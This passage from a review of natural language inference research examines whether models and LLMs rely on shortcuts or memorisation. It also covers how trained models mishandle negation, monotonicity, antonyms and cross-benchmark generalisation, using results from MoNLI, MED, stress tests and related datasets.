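| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
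| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |

Every model that answers directly keeps much more of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Six of the LLMs also keep 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI when given no premise.

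For most of the LLMs, these figures are corrected for answer bias, because damaged input tends to push an LLM towards one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs with their nouns removed, compared with 52% of the intact pairs. Its raw accuracy implies that it kept only 22% of its performance. The correction subtracts each label's average score across all pairs before choosing the highest-scoring label, which raises the figure to 49%. The scores needed for this were not available for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures may be too low.

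Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, is the exception. It keeps nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI and has the highest ANLI accuracy in the table, but the second-lowest on MultiNLI. It may apply a stricter standard of entailment than MultiNLI's annotators, although the study did not test this. The exception rests on one model and 400 pairs per task. The study's eight LLMs do not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to them.

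### Shortcuts or memorised answers?

LLMs could also do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they saw the benchmark during training, a problem known as contamination. This is plausible because MultiNLI has been online for years. If models memorised the pairs, they should do better on damaged pairs from their training data than on new pairs damaged in the same way. If they use shortcuts instead, they should do better on damaged pairs with strong cues, even when those pairs are new.

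Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs of memorisation. When they hid a word that appeared nowhere else in the pair, Qwen3.8-27B recovered it about as often for ANLI as for MultiNLI. They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word sequences from the datasets. They found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises but more than 70% of those in the first two parts of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

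If exposure to the text protected models from damage, ANLI should have held up better than MultiNLI. Within each dataset, pairs whose premise appeared in the training data did no better than the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, but about four would be expected by chance. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and OLMo 3's own data may contain more of the benchmark.

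Evidence for shortcuts on MultiNLI is mixed. A hypothesis-only classifier again separated easy pairs from hard ones. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard pairs, and removing the premise lowered it by 18.1 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", lowered its score more on easy pairs. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern, but removing the nouns lowered GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones.

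The clearest evidence comes from 368 new pairs. Their premises are sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, so none of the eight LLMs could have seen them. Two other LLMs wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled every pair without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only those where the labels matched.

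| | MultiNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Without nouns, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs, though for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gap was only four points. With only nouns and verbs left, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. Memorisation can't explain either result. The reversal is consistent with the cues being in small words such as "not", but this version also removed adjectives, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those words. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, and most pairs had only one annotator, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

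The high scores on intact pairs without cues also show that these models can relate two sentences when they have to. GPT-4o labelled 94.6% of these pairs correctly, and even Muse Glimmer 30B, the weakest LLM on MultiNLI, reached 98%. The pairs were easier than MultiNLI's, partly because the researchers discarded any with disputed labels.

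## Do trained models reverse the inference under negation and quantifiers?

SICK and MultiNLI have too few downward inferences to show whether a model can handle them, so researchers have built separate challenge sets. The two main ones are MoNLI, which tests only "not", and MED, which covers many operators. The strongest encoders tested on them between 2019 and 2021 did well in upward contexts but much worse than guessing in downward contexts.

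### One noun under "not"

Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI) from sentences in SNLI's training set. They replaced a noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific word from WordNet, keeping only replacements that also appear in SNLI's training data and that left a natural sentence. Each pair of original and edited sentences gave two test items, one with the original as the premise and one with the edited version as the premise.

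For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. In the other order the label is neutral, because children who are not holding flowers may be holding ferns. Without "not" in either sentence, the flowers sentence entails the plants sentence, and the reverse order is neutral.

MoNLI has 2,678 pairs. The replaced noun is under "not" in 1,202 and under no downward operator in the other 1,476. Entailment and neutral are equally common in both groups. A model can't tell the two labels apart by counting shared words, because the count stays the same when premise and hypothesis are swapped. Any model trained on SNLI has seen the vocabulary, so unfamiliar words can't be why it fails.

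This design makes it easy to predict the score of a model that ignores "not" and bases its label on the two nouns alone. If it judged every noun pair correctly, it would score 100% without "not" and 0% with it. If it scored 80% without "not", it would score about 20% with it, because adding "not" makes each right answer wrong. The table compares this prediction with the real scores. The RoBERTa figures come from *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), and the rest from Geiger and colleagues.

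| Model | Trained on | Score without "not" | Predicted score with "not" if the model ignores it | Actual score with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (adds up word representations) | SNLI | 64.6% | 35.4% | 22.9% |
| BiLSTM (reads the words in order) | SNLI | 73.2% | 26.8% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 86.6% | 13.4% | 39.4% |
| BERT | SNLI | 94.4% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa (large) | MultiNLI | 95.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |

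BERT and RoBERTa scored almost exactly what a model that ignored "not" would score. This predicted score is approximate because the two groups contain different sentences. An answer of "contradiction" is also wrong in both groups, which may explain why CBOW fell below its predicted score. ESIM did much better than predicted, so "not" affected some of its answers, but most of its answers were still wrong.

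When Geiger and colleagues added MultiNLI to the training data, the results were almost the same, probably because few of its pairs require a model to reverse an inference.

### Why 2.2% is worse than ignorance

BERT got about 26 of the 1,202 pairs with "not" right. A model that didn't know that flowers are plants would have to guess between entailment and neutral, which would get about 601 right and hardly ever fewer than 550. To be wrong as often as BERT, a model has to recognize which noun is more general and then draw the wrong conclusion. BERT's 94.4% accuracy on the pairs without "not" also shows that it had learned the word relations.

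So BERT was consistently following the rule that the sentence with the more general noun follows from the other one. This rule is correct in upward contexts but wrong in downward ones, such as those under "not". A model that follows it will do worse under "not" as its knowledge of words improves. Consistent with this, BERT was the best of Geiger and colleagues' four models on examples without "not" and the worst on examples with it.

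### How MED was built

MoNLI covers only one operator. Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which covers many more, including "every", "few", "hardly ever", "without" and "if". They made most of it in four steps.

1. They took sentences from an existing collection and used a parser and a second program to mark each phrase as upward or downward.
2. They underlined one marked phrase and asked crowdworkers to replace it with something more specific, in three different ways. One worker turned "Tom hardly ever listens to music" into "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll".
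3. They derived the label from the monotonicity calculus, the rules for upward and downward positions: entailment if the phrase was in a downward position, non-entailment if it was in an upward one.
4. They asked three workers to judge each pair as entailment, non-entailment or unnatural.

Workers only had to rewrite a short phrase, so they needed no knowledge of grammar or logic and had little chance to leave annotation artifacts like those in MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored just 24.4% on MED.

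The judges often disagreed with the labels derived from the calculus. The table shows how many of the three judges chose the derived label for each of the 15,339 rewritten sentences.

| Judges who chose the derived label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,069 | 2,285 |
| Two | 1,814 | 2,301 |
| One | 2,295 | 1,915 |
| None | 1,998 | 1,652 |

At least two judges agreed with the calculus on 56% of the downward pairs and 40% of the upward ones. Judges who were too ready to accept a conclusion would produce this difference even if they found downward inference no easier, because at this stage the derived label was always entailment for downward pairs and always non-entailment for upward pairs. Some disagreements also reflect bad sentences, such as "Tom doesn't live in yes", which a judge could rightly call unnatural.

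Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 3,354 pairs on which all three judges agreed with the calculus. They swapped premise and hypothesis where this would reverse the label, which made the labels more balanced. They did not swap synonyms such as "child" and "kid", because each entails the other. This gave 4,068 pairs, to which they added 1,314 from linguistics publications and two older test sets. The finished MED has 5,382 pairs: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone.

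### Scores on MED

In the table, the RoBERTa scores are again from Rozanova and colleagues, and the others are from Yanaka and colleagues.

| Model | Trained on | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label in that column | – | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
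| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| RoBERTa (large) | MultiNLI | 82.1% | 25.8% |

Models that did better on upward pairs generally did worse on downward pairs. KIM, for example, draws on a database of word relations, which should help with both directions, but it scored lower on downward pairs than every other model trained on SNLI. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT but made the same error to nearly the same degree.

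The pattern does not hold for every model. BiMPM was slightly better on downward pairs, and BERT trained on SNLI was close to 50% on both upward and downward pairs. The BERT result is surprising because BERT trained on SNLI showed the most extreme split on MoNLI. The difference may be because MoNLI's sentences come from SNLI, while MED's come from elsewhere and involve many more kinds of change.

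MED merges contradiction with neutral, so an answer of "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negative word, as many models trained on MultiNLI tend to, could therefore score lower on downward pairs. But about 37% of downward pairs are labelled non-entailment, so a model that rejected every downward pair would still score about 37%. BERT scored only 22.8%, so it must have wrongly accepted many pairs as well as wrongly rejected many.

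If anything, merging the neutral and contradiction labels makes models look better than they are, since a model gets credit for answering "contradiction" when the right answer is neutral. But GLUE's creators recommend the merger to anyone who wants to avoid arguments about whether two sentences describe the same person or event, according to a survey of such test sets by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025). Those arguments caused most of the trouble with SICK's labels, and they are nearly always about whether a pair is neutral or a contradiction.

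### "And", "or" and the shorter sentence

Yanaka and colleagues tagged MED's pairs by the kind of language they involve. The pairs with "and" and "or" are the most revealing because they separate judging a phrase's generality by its length from judging it by its meaning. The shorter phrase is normally more general, because adding a modifier makes a phrase more specific. Adding "and" does the same, so "sang and danced" is more specific than "sang". But "sang or danced" is more general than "sang", even though it is longer.

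The table shows which sentence follows from the other in each case, with the accuracy of BERT trained on MultiNLI.

| | Upward context | Downward context |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase with "and" added | the shorter follows from the longer: 94.3% | the longer follows from the shorter: 24.5% |
| Phrase with "or" added | the longer follows from the shorter: 4.2% | the shorter follows from the longer: 80.4% |

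BERT did well when the entailed sentence was the shorter of the two and badly when it was the longer. If it had treated every context as upward, it would have accepted the step from "Every man sang" to "Every man sang or danced" and done well on the upward "or" pairs. It scored 4.2% on those pairs, which suggests it used a cruder rule that tests on HANS also found, namely that a sentence entails whatever is left after some of its words are deleted.

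The other pairs fit this explanation. BERT scored 18.8% on the 2,793 downward pairs that don't depend on word relations, most of which add or remove words, and 46.1% on the 477 that do. Most of its failure on MED therefore came from changes in length. In MoNLI the length never changes, so the errors there must come from the nouns. "Always upward" thus covers two different errors, accepting the shorter sentence and accepting the more general word.

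### "Few", "if" and double reversals

Every model gave the wrong answer to 394 of MED's pairs, and 148 of these are downward inferences with "few". In one, the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" entails the hypothesis "Few of the books had some typical readers". With "a few" in place of "few" it would not, because those books might have had only marginal readers.

Yanaka and colleagues made this replacement throughout, and BERT's answers stayed the same. They also stayed the same when the researchers deleted "few", so the operator had no effect on BERT's labels for these pairs. The disagreement over the first argument of "few" does not matter in this example, which changes the second argument.

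BERT scored 15.8% on the 120 downward pairs with conditionals. In one pair, the premise is "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic", and the hypothesis adds "in the field" after "tomorrow". The calculus treats an if-clause as downward, so the label is entailment. But people don't always reason this way. Someone who promises a picnic if the weather is fine has not promised one if the weather is fine and the car breaks down. Some of BERT's rejections may therefore be reasonable. There are too few of these pairs to affect its overall score much.

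BERT did far better, at 74.2%, on 240 MED pairs in which two downward operators cancel out. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "every" and "not" each reverse the direction. However, a model that ignores both operators also gets these pairs right. BERT's score fell to 28.7% after further training on mostly downward pairs, which would be strange if it had been tracking both reversals.

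Words such as "any" and "ever", which appear mostly in downward contexts, seemed to influence BERT. When the hypothesis contained one, BERT scored 44.0% on downward pairs, about twice its overall downward score, but only 20.3% on upward pairs. It may have used these words as a sign that the direction of entailment had changed, but there are only 64 such upward pairs, and they may be unusual in other ways.

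BERT scored 52.7% on non-monotone pairs, such as those with "exactly". Almost all of these pairs are labeled non-entailment. A model that ignored "exactly" would accept a replacement in one direction and reject it in the other, so it would score about 50% if the two directions were equally common.

### FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set

Two older test sets also cover monotonicity, but with far fewer examples. FraCaS, from 1996, has 346 problems, each with one to five premises and a question to answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know". According to AL Jallad and colleagues, the original project did not test any programs on these problems. Yanaka and colleagues found 37 single-premise monotonicity problems in FraCaS and added them to MED. With only 37 problems, one wrong answer changes the score by almost three percentage points.

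FraCaS also uses the terms differently, in that a problem is upward if the replacement is more general and downward if it is more specific, whatever the context. Yanaka and colleagues had to reclassify the problems, and scores for "upward" pairs from the two sets are not otherwise comparable.

The second set accompanies the GLUE benchmark. To build it, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) made small edits to sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and labelled each pair in both orders, producing about 1,100 examples. MED includes 93 of them. One uses the words "set" and "considered". A meeting time that has been set has also been considered, but the sentences in this example are negative, which reverses the inference. If the timing "has not been considered", it has not been set.

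Wang and colleagues scored 17 models on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

- On downward examples, the models scored between −11 and 12. The one with the highest MultiNLI accuracy, 76.9%, scored −3.
- On examples with universal quantifiers such as "all", 14 of the models scored 70 or more. Wang and colleagues found that spotting the word "all" was often enough.
- Six researchers averaged 80 on a sample of the whole set.

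Wang and colleagues warn against comparing one category with another because the examples differ in difficulty. Their analysis of individual answers is more informative than the scores. Models that compared the two sentences word by word had learned that deleting a word or making it more general signals entailment, but they applied this in the wrong direction in downward contexts. MED and MoNLI later measured the same error on a larger scale.

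### Do people make the same mistake?

People also find downward quantifiers harder, so a low score might only mean that the task is difficult. Experiments have shown this difficulty repeatedly, according to *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect*, which compares "more than half" with "fewer than half". *Witness Sets, Polarity Reversal and the Processing of Quantified Sentences*, by Bott, Klein and Schlotterbeck, reports that downward quantifiers are harder both to check against a situation and to draw inferences from. Geurts and van der Slik found in 2005 that people handle two quantifiers with the same direction better than two with different directions.

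Psychologists disagree about why people find "few" harder to process than "many." Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019), in *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, separate two possible reasons: its negative meaning and its reversal of entailment. *The Domains of Monotonicity Processing* reports that the difficulty depends on how often the direction of entailment is reversed, not on how many downward operators a sentence contains. If so, people track how operators combine, which BERT apparently did not do.

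People are slower and less accurate on difficult inferences, but they don't choose the wrong answer nearly every time. Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree tested 28 students in *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*. One story says that almost no campers "have had a sunburn or caught a cold". The students judged whether it would be reasonable to say that almost no campers have caught a cold, which is a valid downward inference. They accepted 87% of such inferences, and adding "ever" or "any" to the story made no difference.

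The students were much worse at rejecting invalid inferences. They accepted 42% of inferences like "Almost every camper has had a sunburn or caught a cold, so almost every camper has caught a cold." They accepted only 5% of the invalid inferences in simple control questions, so they had understood the task.

These problems all go from a longer sentence with "or" to a shorter one, so they are roughly comparable to MED's "or" pairs. Like BERT, the students favored the shorter sentence, but they were twice as likely to accept it when the inference was valid as when it was invalid. BERT hardly distinguished valid from invalid inferences, scoring 80.4% on downward "or" pairs and 4.2% on upward ones.

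MED's own data are stronger evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the scores. BERT scored 21.2% on the downward pairs that came from crowdworkers. All of these derive from pairs that people had already found clear, since all three judges had agreed with the calculus on each one.

Some valid inferences are odd things to say. Yanaka and colleagues give the example of "I saw a dog" and "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes". The first sentence entails the second, but few people would draw that conclusion unless someone had already mentioned the cat. Yanaka and colleagues use the example to explain why downward inferences are rare, but it is an upward inference, so it casts doubt mainly on the upward "or" pairs. BERT's 4.2% on those pairs may partly reflect people's own reluctance to draw such inferences. The objection is weak against MoNLI, which only replaces one ordinary noun with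 another.

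## Which word meanings and other logical patterns do models get wrong?

On MoNLI, BERT usually identified the more general of two nouns but did not account for the "not" that applied to them. Many inferences depend on other knowledge, such as which words exclude each other, which numbers are compatible and whether a negation affects the conclusion.

### One changed word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. A synonym or a more general word gives entailment, so a girl who is "very sad" is also "very unhappy". A word that excludes the original gives contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. Every replacement word also appears in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar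 vocabulary can't explain models' errors.

After crowdworkers checked the labels, there were 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. The workers were to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Under the strict standard, the saxophone pair would be neutral because a man can hold two instruments.

The new pairs were harder than SNLI's own test pairs for every model but easier for people, whose estimated accuracy was 94.1% on the new pairs and 87.7% on SNLI's.

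| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |

KIM is a version of ESIM that also receives word relations from WordNet. A rule that looked up the two words in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence scored 85.8%, so the test requires little beyond knowledge of words. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any of these systems, so the networks must have missed many exclusions. Adding MultiNLI to the training data reduced the drop for the first three models to between 11 and 19 points.

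Accuracy varied widely with the kind of word.

| Category | Example | Decomposable Attention | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 2.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 15.2% | 66.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 31.7% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 37.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% | 73.5% |
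| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 41.6% | 58.2% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| Colours | red, blue | 85.0% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 97.5% | 86.1% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

The high scores on synonyms are weak evidence that the models had learned what the words mean. A model that predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis nearly repeats the premise would get all the synonyms right and all the contradictions wrong. KIM's 5% on planets is odd, because the WordNet rule got every planet pair right. Evidently, a network given the right word relation may still not use it.

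### Why sister terms are hard

"Mexico" and "Peru" are sister terms because both are countries and neither is more general than the other. The networks in this test started from word representations based on which other words appear nearby. Sister terms appear in similar sentences, so their representations are similar, but so are those of synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa". Similar representations therefore indicate that two words can fill the same gap in a sentence, but not whether both can be true of the same thing.

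The results fit this explanation. Decomposable Attention, which keeps its word representations fixed during training, scored 46.2% on contradictions whose two words had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6. Its accuracy fell steadily with higher similarity, to 20.2% for pairs above 0.9. Schmitt and Schütze's (2019) *SherLIiC* test, built from 3,985 candidate inferences that all looked plausible by this kind of evidence, was difficult for existing NLI models.

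ESIM can adjust its word representations during training, but it mostly learned mutually exclusive words one pair at a time. It scored 40.2% on word pairs that never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6% on pairs that appeared one to four times, and over 90% on pairs that appeared at least five times. This is inefficient, because a single rule that different countries exclude each other would cover all 1,225 pairs of fifty countries.

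Logic-based programs can state directly that two words exclude each other, but not all dictionary opposites do. The system in *Combining Axiom Injection and Knowledge Base Completion for Efficient Natural Language Inference* turns each pair of antonyms into an axiom that nothing can be both. One of the paper's example axioms is that no parent is a child, although every parent is somebody's child.

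BERT largely overcame this failure. Chien and Kalita trained it on MultiNLI and tested it on the pairs that Glockner and colleagues had built. The base version scored 92.2% and the large version 94.2%, about the same as the human estimate. The base version must have recognised at least 91% of the contradictions, even if it got every entailment and neutral pair right. Chien and Kalita think BERT most likely did well because it was pretrained on a huge and varied body of text.

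### Stress tests built from MultiNLI errors

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started by examining 100 errors that a strong model made on MultiNLI. They attributed 29 to word overlap, 13 to negation, 12 to missing world knowledge, 5 to antonyms and 4 to numbers. They found no obvious cause for 26. They then generated a large test for each of six problems. The table gives the average accuracy of the four strongest models they tested. For tests with two halves, it uses the matched MultiNLI half.

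| Test | How they built it | Average accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | – | 72.4% | – |
| Antonyms | replace one word with its WordNet antonym | 19.4% | 53.0 |
| Numerical reasoning | change a number, or add "more than" or "less than" | 27.6% | 44.8 |
| Negation | add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 47.1% | 25.3 |
| Word overlap | add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 52.3% | 20.1 |
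| Length mismatch | add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 54.8% | 17.6 |
| Spelling | swap two letters, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | 61.1% | 11.3 |

Random guessing would score 33%, so the models did worse than chance on antonyms. They mostly erred by answering "entailment", as one would expect of models that rely on shared words. Doubtful labels can't explain such low scores, because annotators confirmed the contradiction in 86 of 100 sampled pairs. Seeing an antonym pair in training helped, but the models still failed on some pairs they had seen. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right, 90% had appeared in a contradiction in the training data, but so had 57% of those that both got wrong.

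The numerical test uses sentences from algebra problems. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" if 350 means exactly 350. Swapping the sentences gives a neutral pair, and changing only the number gives a contradiction. The models labelled most of the neutral pairs and contradictions as entailments. They also labelled many entailments as contradictions, probably because MultiNLI's crowdworkers often used "more than" and "less than" to write false sentences.

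In the negation test, models predicted "neutral" more often, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the extra words making the two sentences less alike. If "not" had misled the models, they should have predicted "contradiction" more often, so the test measures the effect of negation less than its name suggests. When Naik and colleagues trained a simple network on examples with the added phrase, its accuracy on this test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. Its accuracy was only 49.0% when they replaced the phrase in the test with "green is not red", so it had learned to ignore one particular phrase.

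Pretraining did not remove these weaknesses. Chien and Kalita report that the large BERT averaged 77.2% on the five tests other than numerical reasoning, 8.6 points below its MultiNLI score. ESIM scored lower on both but fell by a similar amount, averaging 68.4% on the five tests, 8.4 points below its MultiNLI score.

### When negation changes the label

Models can often ignore negation in the standard benchmarks and still get the label right. Hossain and colleagues found that about half the negations they sampled from MultiNLI made no difference to the label, as did 48% in SNLI and 76% in RTE. RoBERTa accordingly scored about the same on MultiNLI's development pairs with negation (88.0%) as on the whole development set (87.9%). Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco later found the same pattern in eight datasets covering six language tasks (*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding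 Corpora*).

To make negation matter more, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each of the three NLI benchmarks and made three new versions of each pair, negating the main verb of the premise, of the hypothesis, or of both. Annotators then labelled the 4,500 new pairs. One example from SNLI consists of an original pair and its three negated versions.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
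| Two people are working on computers | Two people are near the computers | entailment |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are near the computers | neutral |
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are not near computers | contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are not near computers | neutral |

Both sentences in the last pair contain "not", as in MoNLI's negated pairs, and a model that ignored both words would wrongly answer "entailment". Models trained on the original benchmarks did much worse on the new pairs. The next table shows RoBERTa's results. For the last two columns, the researchers kept 30% of the new pairs for testing and added the other 70% to the training data.

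| Source | Original pairs | New pairs | Most common label among new pairs | Held-out new pairs, before extra training | Held-out new pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 51.9% | 56.5% | 52.0% | 75.3% |
| MultiNLI | 87.9% | 66.7% | 39.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% |

Part of the gain on RTE may come from learning that most of the new pairs are not entailments. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gain on MultiNLI is tiny because its sentences are longer and more varied. This is a more likely cause than the small number of extra pairs (1,050) relative to MultiNLI's training data, because SNLI's training set is even larger and RoBERTa gained 23 points there.

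Some of the new labels are doubtful. Annotators decided that "Tropical Storm Debby is not blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" entails "A tropical storm has not caused loss of life". Under the strict standard it does not, because another storm may have killed people, so a model that rejects the inference is marked wrong for a defensible answer. The negation was still irrelevant to the label in 43% of a sample of the new MultiNLI pairs.

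Training on these pairs did not teach models to handle every kind of negation. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tests negations that apply to only part of a sentence, as in "Not the first time that they pulled that off", which implies that they did pull it off. The best model was a RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI and then on the pairs from Hossain and colleagues. It did worse when the negation was part of a word with another function, such as "nobody", than when it was a separate "not". Negation combined with a quantifier was hardest.

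### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

A model that has learned inference in general should do well on any benchmark. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and tested them on those two benchmarks and on SICK. The table shows results for three of the six models.

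| Training data | Test data | ESIM | KIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 54.6% | 59.1% |

Annotators for SNLI and MultiNLI received almost the same instructions, so different labelling rules can explain little of the drop in scores when a model trained on one corpus is tested on the other. On SNLI's test set, ESIM scores 21.6 points lower after training on MultiNLI than after training on SNLI, and BERT scores 10.0 points lower. On MultiNLI's test set, training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI lowers their scores by 17.6 and 8.5 points, respectively. Pretraining therefore roughly halved the loss on unfamiliar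 text. KIM's word relations, which helped a lot with single-word changes, made little difference here.

On SICK, even BERT did hardly better than a program that always answers "neutral", which would score 56.9%. The sentences are not too hard for BERT, which reaches about 86% when trained on SICK itself. If the models alone were at fault, BERT should have kept much of the advantage it has on the other two benchmarks. It didn't, which suggests that the labelling rules are a large part of the problem.

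Talman and Chatzikyriakidis observe that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI, closer to the logical one. SNLI often treats two sentences as contradictory if they describe different states of affairs. For example, BERT predicted "contradiction" for a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road covered with leaves. That is correct by SNLI's rules, but SICK labels the pair neutral.

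Experts changed about 11% of SICK's labels when they relabelled it on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. As a rough estimate, a model that applied this assumption perfectly would lose about 11 of the roughly 30 points that separate BERT's scores here from its score after training on SICK. SNLI's labelling of unrelated scenes as contradictory and SICK's larger share of neutral pairs probably account for more of the gap.

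Other errors can only come from the model. BERT labelled the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral, although the sentences contradict each other under either set of rules. It also failed to predict that a sentence about a tan dog catching a ball entails one about a dog with a tan coat catching a ball.

### Same reasoning, different words

Switching benchmarks changes the vocabulary, sentence structure and labelling rules at once. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) changed only a word that the premise and hypothesis share. For example, a yellow dog running in a field is running outdoors, and so is a teenage dog, so the label stays the same.

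They used models such as BERT to propose replacement nouns, verbs and adjectives. A replacement had to fit both sentences, belong to the same word class as the original and be at least as probable in context. In a final check of 100 new pairs from each of three test sets, at least 91% were fluent and kept the original reasoning.

Fine-tuned encoders were about as accurate on individual new pairs as on the originals. The researchers also grouped the new pairs by the original they came from, and counted an original as solved only if a model got a set share of its variants right. Most models matched their accuracy on the originals only when this share was about 50% or lower. Models generally had more trouble with replaced verbs than with replaced nouns, and the least trouble with replaced adjectives.

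The 50% figure sounds worse than it is. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of originals solved must equal the accuracy on individual variants. Unless a model gets all or none of each original's variants right, the share it solves will be above its accuracy at low thresholds and below it at high ones, so the two figures must cross somewhere in between. The decline at high thresholds is still a weakness, because it means that a model's answer often depends on a word that has no bearing on the inference. The two LLMs in the study, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, declined especially steeply, but both are small models from 2024.

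### Do a model's answers fit together?

Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested whether a model's answers are compatible with one another. They replaced a word in each hypothesis with an antonym from WordNet, then had a model label three pairs: premise and hypothesis, hypothesis and changed hypothesis, and premise and changed hypothesis. The first two labels limit what the third can be. The table shows how often four models trained on MultiNLI broke each of these rules on MultiNLI pairs.

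| Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis and changed hypothesis | Premise and changed hypothesis | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | must be entailment | 6–10% |
| entailment | contradiction | must be contradiction | 26–35% |
| neutral | entailment | can't be contradiction | 2–5% |
| neutral | contradiction | can't be entailment | 1–2% |

In one case, the premise is that a more powerful brain has a more urgent need to be physically smaller. The model predicted that this entails both that the brain "needs to be smaller to be more powerful" and that it "needs to be smaller to be less powerful", although it had labelled these two hypotheses a contradiction. The bottom two rules are easier to satisfy because each forbids only one label, while the top two each forbid two. This may explain part of the difference in the rates.

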